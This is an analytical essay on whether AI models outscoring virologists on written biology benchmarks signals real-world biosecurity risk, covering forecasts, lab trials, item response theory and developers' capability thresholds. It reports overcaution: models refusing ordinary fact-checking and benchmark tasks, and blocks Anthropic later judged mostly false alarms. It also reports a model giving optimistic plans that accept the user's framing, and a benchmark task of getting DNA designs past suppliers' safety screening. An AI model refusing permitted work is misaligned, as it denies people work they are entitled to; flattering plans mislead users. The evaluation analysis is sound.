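The trial's result also surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core sequence.

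| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. One explanation is that skilled people forget how hard their work was to learn. Someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times no longer notices most of the decisions involved, and so overlooks them when predicting how a beginner will do.

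The virologists misjudged beginners much more than they misjudged AI. They expected more than four times as many unaided novices to succeed as did. But their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. A rise of a third is close to the trial's pooled estimate, a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, though that estimate is very uncertain.

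These results could be partly due to chance, because there were only 17 virologists. Neither difference between them and the other respondents was statistically significant (P = 0.179 for the internet group and 0.065 for the model group). Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasts many times, and the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of cases. The team calls this robust, but it leaves a fair chance that another sample would have produced a different order.

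Even if the difference is real, it may have more to do with forecasting than with laboratory skill. Superforecasters are used to multiplying probabilities. A virologist who thinks that two in three novices could manage each of three unrelated tasks should predict that about 30% will manage all three, but someone who doesn't do the calculation can easily guess too high. Virologists also mostly see beginners who have a supervisor, whereas these novices had no teacher.

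Active Site made a similar mistake after consulting experts and running pilot tests. Its estimate of unaided success was almost exactly right for cell culture but far too high for cloning. If experienced people mainly forgot how hard hand skills are to learn, they should have misjudged cell culture instead. They may underrate how many choices a beginner must get right before the physical work can succeed, which would fit what the notebooks show about cloning. The forecasts for virus production were also far too high, but choices and handling are too closely mixed in that task for the result to support either explanation.

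Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. They also estimated the risk that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

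The forecasters overestimated the models before, but they may now be underestimating them. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a surprisingly narrow range given that the trial was too small to rule out even a doubling of the success rate in 2025. They also answered before anyone had re-coded the notebooks. If 2026 models have stopped making the cloning mistakes, and the novices who made the wrong choices were about as capable as the rest, the success rate could already be near the 11% the forecasters expected for 2030.

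## Does a model's score mean what a person's score means?

People's written and practical scores correlate partly because bench work improves both. A language model can learn from papers and online discussions to recognise a failed experiment, but these give it no practice at physical lab work.

Even if virologists' written test scores track their practical skill, that correlation may be useless for judging a model. Among virologists, years in a laboratory may improve both test scores and practical skill, but a model has never had that experience. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it would be useless for judging adults, whose feet have stopped growing.

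### When equal scores reflect different abilities

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure ability, call part of this problem a lack of *measurement invariance*. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. On a maths exam full of long word problems, for example, a recent immigrant could score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at maths, because the exam also tests reading.

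Researchers can check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups by comparing members of each who have similar total scores. If one group still does much better on certain questions, those questions probably measure something else as well. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison of virologists and models on VCT. It would be difficult because each virologist answered only some of the questions, so each question has few human answers.

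A model's score would mean something different from a person's if the model had exploited clues in the answer options. SecureBio has updated VCT to make such shortcuts harder. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on both the original and updated versions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6% on the original. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the model's lead.

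Even so, models and people seem to find different things hard. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. A Chinese article, DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks. When counting bacterial colonies on a plate, the model missed some, counted some empty spots as colonies and ended up about 12% above the reference figure.

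The same model scored roughly 58% on VCT. People's counts vary too, and one miscount is weak evidence. But it would be very unusual for a virologist to outscore almost every colleague on difficult troubleshooting questions and then count empty spots as colonies.

UK AISI's results also suggest that the questions that are harder for models are not the ones that are harder for people. A model first outscored experts on AISI's written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, but none did so on its image-based questions until mid-2025. A trained biologist, by contrast, would probably find it easier to look at a plate than to interpret a written description of it.

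Even if VCT had measurement invariance, measuring exactly the same knowledge in people and models, their scores would not be equivalent. A person's score is evidence of knowledge and, because of how people usually acquire that knowledge, weak evidence of practical skill. A model's score is evidence only of knowledge, because a model cannot physically do laboratory work.

### Which questions still separate models

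A percentage score counts every question equally. *Item response theory* instead estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from all the test takers' right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones.

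Suppose that a is 1 and two models differ in ability by one unit. On a question whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, the weaker model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and the stronger one 73%. On a question four units easier, their chances are 98% and 99%, so their answers to it give almost no information about which model is better.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this approach in the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* to examine what models can do now that they couldn't before. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a set of tasks at the frontier still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

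An overall score can hide much of the progress that matters. If a test has 200 questions that every current model answers correctly and 100 that are still hard, a model that improves from 20% to 50% on the hard questions raises its total only from 73% to 83%.

This is a good reason to pay attention to small increases in total scores, but it is not evidence that the hard questions measure danger, since their relevance to real-world risk is a theoretical judgement. A question can also be hard because its answer key is wrong. Item response theory can expose some of these questions, because stronger models tend to miss them more often than weaker ones, but not those that every model fails.

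Such questions can make up a large part of a difficult test. On the LabBench test of laboratory decisions, Reilly and colleagues found that five leading models all failed 182 of the 406 marking criteria and all met another 31, so fewer than half of the criteria distinguished between the models. When the team added its one-sentence hints to five decisions that every model had got wrong, GPT-6 Astra got all five right. Those five decisions were therefore not broken, but most of the 182 failed criteria remain unchecked.

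*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the same method to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The method could predict a model's performance from only 1% to 3% of the questions. That would make testing much cheaper, but the method predicts only how a model would do on the rest of the benchmark. A short test can perfectly reproduce the result of a long one even if neither is related to performance in a laboratory.

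In principle, item response theory could also put virologists and models on one scale, even though they answered different numbers of questions. This would fix one of the problems with comparing their VCT scores. But it assumes that a question that is hard for people is equally hard for models, and the colony count makes that doubtful.

### More realistic questions

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, divides the evidence for a test's validity into five kinds: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Biology benchmarks have recently become much stronger on content validity, which is how well the questions represent the work. They have improved much less on criterion validity, which is how well scores track an outcome measured outside the test.

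OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience. Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks and agreed in 98.3% of their ratings that a task reflected realistic work. GPT-Rosalind, the best model tested, passed 36.1% of the tasks. It passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those that came with files, figures or links.

The tasks with files may also have been harder in other ways, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about tests that describe a problem entirely in words. OpenAI says that a high score shows realistic ability on single tasks, and that measuring the effect on research would require studies in working laboratories.

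Models also scored lower on *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the same team's more realistic replacement for LAB-Bench. It has more than 1,900 tasks. Models must now write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and often have to find the relevant paper or file themselves. The new troubleshooting questions use longer protocols, and the cloning questions require a complete design, which software then checks. On the types of task that both versions cover, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2*.

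The models' scores fell because the older test had given them some help that a researcher doesn't get, such as a list of possible answers or the right figure already cut out of the paper. This fall would matter less if people's scores fell by as much. Results from OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA suggest that people's scores fall too, but nobody seems to have given both versions of a test to the same people and models.

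### Code that ran on a real robot

Some newer tests require the model to do part of the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and check their own results. The agents had to design pieces of DNA that fit together, get such a design past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and write code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids.

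Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks. Every model outscored the median expert on each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs. The models did worst on the safety checks, which had no published method to follow, and several leading models refused to attempt them.

The experts' average of 0.20 on the robot task is a poor measure of their laboratory skill, because many of them could presumably have done the same work by hand. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experts fell behind most consistently on coding. Their attempts also averaged close to the five-hour limit, so some may have run out of time.

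This test clearly lacks measurement invariance. A biologist who knows which liquids to combine can fail because of a programming mistake, while a model that codes fluently loses few marks that way. The gap between 0.20 and a perfect score is mostly evidence about programming ability.

Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The model's code assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. With only three attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 30%, but the trial produced a physical result, which most written tests can't.

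The model had a lot of help from people. The task used a commercial kit, and a human assistant gave the model its instructions, photographs of the robot, the position of each material and the starting concentrations of DNA. The assistant also ran the code and passed error messages back until the code worked. The DNA still had to go into bacteria and then to a sequencing company to confirm the result.

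The model succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it didn't always check its code thoroughly in the simulator, whereas with the real robot, the human assistant kept sending errors back to it until the code ran. So a score on a computer-based test can understate what a model achieves with a person's help.

### Laboratories that models can operate

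Other projects have given models a larger role in physical experiments. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a cloning protocol over several rounds. DeepTech describes a second OpenAI project, this one with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. It also describes AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a test that a group of universities and companies published in November 2026.

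*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research. The table shows who did what in each project.

| Project | The model's part | What people supplied | Outcome |
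|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio | Proposed changes and analysed the results | The goal, a simple experimental system and the laboratory work | 79 times the cloning efficiency |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks | Designed mixtures for making protein | An automated laboratory | Over 36,000 mixtures tested, about 40% lower cost |
| AISLE | Chose each experiment from earlier measurements | Two automated laboratories, shared control software and simulated copies of the equipment | No success in 54 runs of the hardest task |
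| AutoDNA | Planned experiments and coordinated the instruments | The laboratory itself, materials, repairs and some interpretation | Stored a message in DNA and read it back |
| Sequitur's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Ran a project lasting several weeks, in simulation | A simulated, well-equipped laboratory, then no further guidance | OpenAI has not yet set a level for concern |

GPT-5's two successes show that a model can improve real experiments when it gets measurements back. Both began with a working system and a single number to improve, whereas a novice usually has nothing working yet and no obvious thing to measure. A 79-fold gain is also less impressive if the original protocol was inefficient.

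AISLE is more informative about models' limits, since it gave seven models the same tasks on the same equipment and counted their failures. The models carried out 4,079 physical experiments in relatively simple chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour. In most tasks to find the best mixture, a model had only 12 rounds.

GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on these tasks in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. Real measurements are noisy and the standard for success was strict, so experienced chemists might also have struggled within 12 rounds. But anyone who had seen only the simulated score would have expected a much better result. Sequitur's test calls for caution too, because a model that handles samples and recovers from mistakes in simulation may do much worse with real samples.

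AISLE also tested practical troubleshooting. In 20 runs, the equipment began dispensing the wrong amounts without warning, and the models got back to the target in 12 of them. Gemini, which had been the best at finding mixtures on real equipment, failed in all three of its runs. In one run, Claude repeated an old mixture, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round.

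Claude would have earned full marks for that diagnosis on a written test, but it helped little at the bench until Claude changed what it did next. Kimi, a Chinese model, noticed the same kind of inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered.

AutoDNA raises the separate question of whether practical skill will still matter if machines do the handling. Turner notes that such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need, but still depend on human expertise even when the person making the request has none. Much of the skill is in the equipment and in the staff who configure, supply and repair it. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals.

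If laboratories like this became widely available, a model's ability to plan would matter more, because its user would need less manual skill. Getting access to the laboratory would then be one of the main obstacles to misuse. Turner wants operators to screen proposed experiments before running them, but AutoDNA's existing checks cover only technical errors.

### Computer security, where the test can be the task

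In computer security, a model can do the whole job itself. It can look for a flaw in software, write an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and run it to see whether it works. Evaluators can therefore test practical skill directly instead of inferring it from written answers.

UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. By October 2025, the best models were completing about half of them, and one model had completed some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years.

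The order of difficulty on these tasks looks similar for people and models, since models managed the apprentice tasks before any expert ones. This is some evidence that performance on the tasks means roughly the same thing in both groups, but it is weaker than it looks because the levels are judgements about what people would need to do the tasks, not measured success rates.

In the same period, models scored up to 60% higher than PhD holders on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions (about 61%, compared with the experts' 38%). Models may have compared less well with people in computer security because completing tasks is harder for them than answering questions. This is more likely than their being beyond PhD level in biology but only halfway through an apprenticeship in computer security. UK AISI's report gives no scores on written security questions for these models, so we can't use it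 to check this explanation within computer security.

In the biology tasks, the models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases, even without being told which ones they needed. But they struggled to complete the design of a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, and sometimes put the sequences together in the wrong order. Designing a plasmid requires no physical lab work, so the models' high scores on written questions overstated even what they could do on a computer.

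Models showed a similar weakness on longer cyber tasks in 2025. UK AISI built a practice computer network, designed an attack on it in nine stages, and published results for the first three. Models were increasingly able to complete the first stage, which was the easiest of the three, but they rarely completed the second or third, even when UK AISI tested each stage separately.

UK AISI also raised one leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the instructions and tools around it, without changing the model itself. A person's skill depends on tools too, but two weeks of someone else's work rarely changes it so much. A model's score therefore partly reflects the testers' effort, and a low score may later rise.

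These results are now old. In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about old flaws in training, so it also built a test using flaws from June to August 2026.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in computer security but only the lower High threshold in biology and chemistry. The model scores nearly three times as high as specialists on VCT, but that was evidently not enough for the Critical threshold in biology. The thresholds describe different dangers, so OpenAI's judgment doesn't show that the model is better at security than at biology.

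Models may be turning knowledge into performance faster in computer security because they get quick feedback. DeepTech points out that a program can be run and tested at once, whereas each laboratory experiment takes time and materials, and its result may reflect a faulty instrument. This makes real experiments harder to use for large-scale training. If quick feedback is the main reason, the gap between written scores and performance in biology should last longer, although automated laboratories could narrow it.

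### Did written scores predict performance?

Researchers would need written and practical results for many models to answer this question properly, but only a few published figures can be paired. The table compares two of OpenAI's models on VCT and on three tests closer to practical work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (written virology questions) | about 54% | about 58% | 4 |
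| BioBasicsBench (reading laboratory data) | 43.8% | 66.7% | 23 |
| ExploitBench (working exploits) | 78.5% | 100% | at least 21 |
| ExploitGym (working exploits) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12 |

The newer model did better on all four tests, so VCT ranked the models correctly. But VCT showed hardly any progress, while the score for reading laboratory data rose by half. In another comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and three points lower on SecureBio's harder version of the task about DNA suppliers' safety checks. Differences that small may be chance.

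A test can also rank two models correctly just because one is newer. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together across generations, just as shoe size and reading ability rise together across school years. Comparing models from the same period is a stricter check, and the little evidence available is less favourable to VCT. Grok 4.6 has the highest published VCT score, above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But its successor, Grok 4.7, met only 30% of the criteria on LabBench, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met 41%.

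## Is outscoring specialists evidence of hazardous capability?

Developers have to decide how to protect each new model before they release it, usually within weeks and without a laboratory trial, so they can't wait for better evidence about what these scores mean. Their policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards. They judge whether a model has reached a threshold partly by comparing its scores with those of specialists.

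### Safeguards for risks that nobody could rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg quote its explanation that the step was "precautionary and provisional", because the model's improved knowledge and abilities meant that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

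An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not reached even Anthropic's most conservative biological thresholds. The company could still take reassurance from the tests then, but by 2025 it no longer could.

Outsiders had trouble checking the evidence. In one written trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic would have treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that this would mean a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale.

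OpenAI took the same approach. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" level in the company's framework (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code, as High in biology and chemistry, and then did the same with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. According to a copy of OpenAI's statement on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this and called its approach precautionary.

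Specialists' scores matter to this kind of reasoning mainly because, once a model outscores specialists, its developer can no longer cite a low score as a sign that the model adds little danger.

### What the thresholds now require

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The table compares them with OpenAI's High threshold in biology and, for contrast, its Critical threshold in computer security, which OpenAI set out before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

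| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | How specialists come into it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | Matching the virologists' average on VCT counts as notable |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons | Experts rate the model's advice, and one test compares it with skilled people |
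| OpenAI, High in biology | Meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm | Several written tests have specialist baselines |
| OpenAI, Critical in computer security | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal | Experts help assess what the model can do |

None of these definitions requires a model to outscore anyone. Evaluators can test something close to the defined capability in computer security, but in biology they test knowledge and then have to judge how much that knowledge would help a person.

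VCT scores now have very little effect on Anthropic's decisions. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 easily passed the score that Anthropic considers notable. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks, above the threshold of 0.80. Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway, as it had for less capable models. Under this approach, only a surprisingly low score could have raised a question about the classification.

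Anthropic also acknowledges that once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a reasonable use of its staff, but outsiders then learn less about how dangerous the model would be without those safeguards. The policy has moved in this direction. According to *Section 2*, the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

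The CB-2 decision is a better test of whether outscoring specialists is enough to show hazardous capability. In one task, Mythos 5.1 had to work out from laboratory data how RNA sequences relate to a measured property, then design better sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model beat three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers but did not reach CB-2.

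Those two conclusions are consistent, because Anthropic regards the RNA task as necessary but insufficient evidence. It gave more weight to what happened when experts worked with the model. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant advice that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found that some figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more and that others were guesses.

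These ratings bear more directly on the threshold than a VCT score does, but they come from only three chemists, who disagreed so much that a fourth could change the overall impression.

In November, Anthropic had teams of scientists use Claude Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to have produced a lot of work quickly, but the plans still looked hard to carry out.

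Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but wants to know what number would have changed the decision. This is a fair complaint, because unless Anthropic names a level in advance, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the conclusion. The judgement is also getting harder. In June 2026, Anthropic described the same decision about Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models.

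OpenAI's classification no longer distinguishes between its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol received the same rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The written tests are still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test among its evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biology evaluations for the High and Critical levels.

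Some of the newer evaluations depend less on specialists' answers. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, so the model is scored against laboratory results rather than expert consensus. The sample is small, and predicting a result is different from obtaining one, but the test is a step towards criterion validity. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with new biological threats. They found it weak at this, despite its high VCT score.

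Ho and Berg estimate that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations in mid-2025, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Yet Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included no human scores for comparison.

### Why a pass means less than a failure

A test that is good at ruling out a danger can still be poor at showing that one exists. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models would materially help someone to cause harm. Of those 200, 95% pass a written test, because a model that gives useful help will usually know the answers. But 60% of the other 800 also pass, because a model can know the answers without being much help to anyone.

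So 190 hazardous models pass, along with 480 of the rest. That means about 28% of the 670 models that pass are hazardous, compared with about 3% (10 of 330) of those that fail. Before the test, any given model had a 20% probability of being hazardous, so a pass raises that probability by about 8 points and a failure lowers it by about 17.

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A 20% probability is odds of one to four, or 0.25. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth.

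These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry arises whenever hazardous models nearly always pass and many other models pass too.

As models improve, a pass becomes even weaker evidence of hazardous capability. If every hazardous model passes and so do 98% of the others, a pass raises the probability that a model is hazardous only from 20% to 20.3%. This may already be true of VCT if the pass mark is the specialists' average, which leading models have exceeded since about 2024. A failure would still be strong evidence against hazardous capability, but leading models no longer fail.

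Raising the pass mark to, say, 80% would make some models fail again. That would help only if hazardous models are more likely than others to reach the new mark, and nobody knows what VCT score corresponds to success in practical laboratory work.

Developers could also combine several tests. If a model passed three tests like the one in the example, and the results were independent, the probability would rise from 20% to about 50%. But a model that does well on one written biology test usually does well on others, for much the same reasons, so the second and third passes would raise the probability far less.

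A laboratory trial is more informative when its result is positive than when it is null, roughly the reverse of a written test. Active Site's trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of completing the core tasks. Suppose we count a doubling as material help, start again from a 20% probability that models provide it, and allow a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive result would have raised that probability to about 64%, while a null result lowers it only to about 14%. The actual result is a little more reassuring, since slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without. On these assumptions, the trial's null result is still less reassuring than a failed written test would be, even though the trial is far more realistic.

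### Knowing more, advising as well, and passing on skill

"The model outscores specialists" can suggest three different claims: that the model knows more than specialists do, that it can replace their advice, and that it gives a user a specialist's skill.

To show that a model knows more than specialists, evaluators need to give it and a reasonable number of specialists the same questions, with similar time and effort, and mark the answers against a reliable key. VCT meets much of this standard for virology troubleshooting. Even so, the score may not reflect how much help the public can get from the model. SecureBio excludes questions the model refused from its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, so they measure performance only on the questions it answered.

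To replace a specialist's advice, a model has to answer good questions, identify what the user left out, and sometimes say that the plan is wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to accept the user's framing, gave optimistic plans, and revised them only when challenged. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to use the model for a harmful design, they needed their expertise to ask questions that got useful answers, and their plans were still only marginally feasible.

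The right experiment would give people with a practical problem either a model or a specialist to consult, then compare how the work turned out. No published biology trial appears to have done this. Anthropic's exercises on crop disease come closest, since generalists with a model produced plans about as good as those of specialists. But the specialists had the model too, and nobody carried out the plans.

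The most demanding claim is that a model gives its user a specialist's skill. Testing it requires random assignment, physical work, and a group of specialists doing the same tasks. Active Site's trial had the first two but no specialists, so it can't show how much of the gap in skill between a novice and a virologist the models closed. Few participants in either group completed the tasks, so it is very unlikely that models available in mid-2025 closed most of that gap.

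The thresholds, however, don't require a model to turn novices into specialists. A model could double a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% and still leave that person far less capable than any virologist. Whether this counts as "meaningful" help depends on how many people would try and how much harm a success would do. So a developer can accept that AI models don't give novices a specialist's skill and still classify a model as hazardous without contradiction.

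A user with real skill may still lack a laboratory. Ho and Berg cite virologists who argue that suitable facilities are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. People who are more worried reply that many people already have access to such facilities. Neither a VCT score nor a trial that supplies the laboratory can help resolve this disagreement.

### Four views of what developers should do

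Ho and Berg supported Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 despite finding the evidence weak. A precaution needs only a plausible danger and a large enough possible loss. Ho and Berg also note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions, so they suggest that outside evaluators may deserve more trust.

Brent and McKelvey are more worried. They think relying on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They want tests built around the elements that make a technical project succeed, and think broader measures may be needed even if the tests improve.

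They have a point about tacit knowledge, because a developer who is sure that hand skill will stop novices can dismiss any written score. SpaceXAI may have come close to this mistake when it inferred limited uplift despite reporting the highest published VCT score, though its conclusion was about people with training. But even an improved written benchmark would have the asymmetry described above unless someone checked it against practical work.

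Active Site's researchers draw that conclusion from their trial and call for hands-on laboratory studies to validate AI biosecurity assessments. Ho and Berg agree that such studies would provide much stronger evidence, and suggest running them about every six months. They warn that a laboratory trial can exaggerate the danger, for example by supplying the equipment, or understate it by giving participants too little time. A company that waited for a positive trial before adding safeguards might wait too long, since even a large trial can miss a substantial effect.

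Other critics think researchers are studying the wrong people, because trained scientists should benefit from a better model before novices do. If they are right, a trial with novices would detect the danger late. Some past attackers also had training. The FBI, for example, concluded that a trained scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

The usual reply is that untrained people far outnumber trained ones. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would make an attempt and how much a model would raise their chance of success. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 trained people would each make an attempt. If a model raises the novices' chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, it adds 0.1 expected successes. If it raises the trained people's chance from 5% to 10%, it adds 0.5. With 10,000 novices, it would add 1 expected success among them, and the novices would matter more. Nobody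 has good estimates of the real figures.

Recent evidence partly supports the critics. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with work that enhances dangerous viruses. Anthropic cautions that these cases are not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help, and that such research can have legitimate purposes.

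Most security experts seem to have a different priority. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 of them, who saw a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat. In the survey, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. The survey collected informed opinions about risk and did not measure uplift.

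If the main danger is that models help trained people, the specialists' low VCT scores could indicate how much room there is for such help. A virologist who scores 22% has bench skills but lacks many of the answers. A model that scores 60% can't do bench work, but it could supply some of those answers. The two together could plausibly be more capable than either alone, though this hasn't been tested.

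### What a wrong decision costs

A developer can err by leaving a hazardous model without adequate safeguards or by restricting a model that would have done little harm.

The second mistake is easier to observe. Anthropic releases the same underlying model as Claude Fable, with stricter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos, with more permissive ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the cut is a fair guide, most of the earlier blocks stopped requests that Anthropic was willing to allow.

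Refusals also hinder biosecurity researchers. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity tests, but nearly every model refused, so Turner finished the checking by hand. That was only an inconvenience, but similar refusals could delay work on vaccines or treatments without the people who would have benefited ever knowing.

Leaving a hazardous model unprotected could contribute to a pandemic. The probability may be very low, but the loss could be enormous, and neither is known precisely.

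In the earlier example, whether to add safeguards depends on both the test result and the harm each mistake would do. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that safeguards always work. A developer should add them if the harm from leaving a hazardous model unprotected, multiplied by the probability that the model is hazardous, exceeds the harm from needless restrictions, multiplied by the probability that the model is harmless. If the probability of hazard is 28%, safeguards are worthwhile when leaving a hazardous model unprotected would do more than about 2.5 times as much harm as needless restrictions. If the probability is 3%, it would have to do more than 32 times as much.

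If leaving a hazardous model unprotected is 10 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should use the test result to decide whether to add safeguards. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should add safeguards whatever the result, and doesn't need the test for this decision. People who think a pandemic is at stake may therefore care little whether a model beats virologists, while those who expect less damage have good reason to argue about what the score means.

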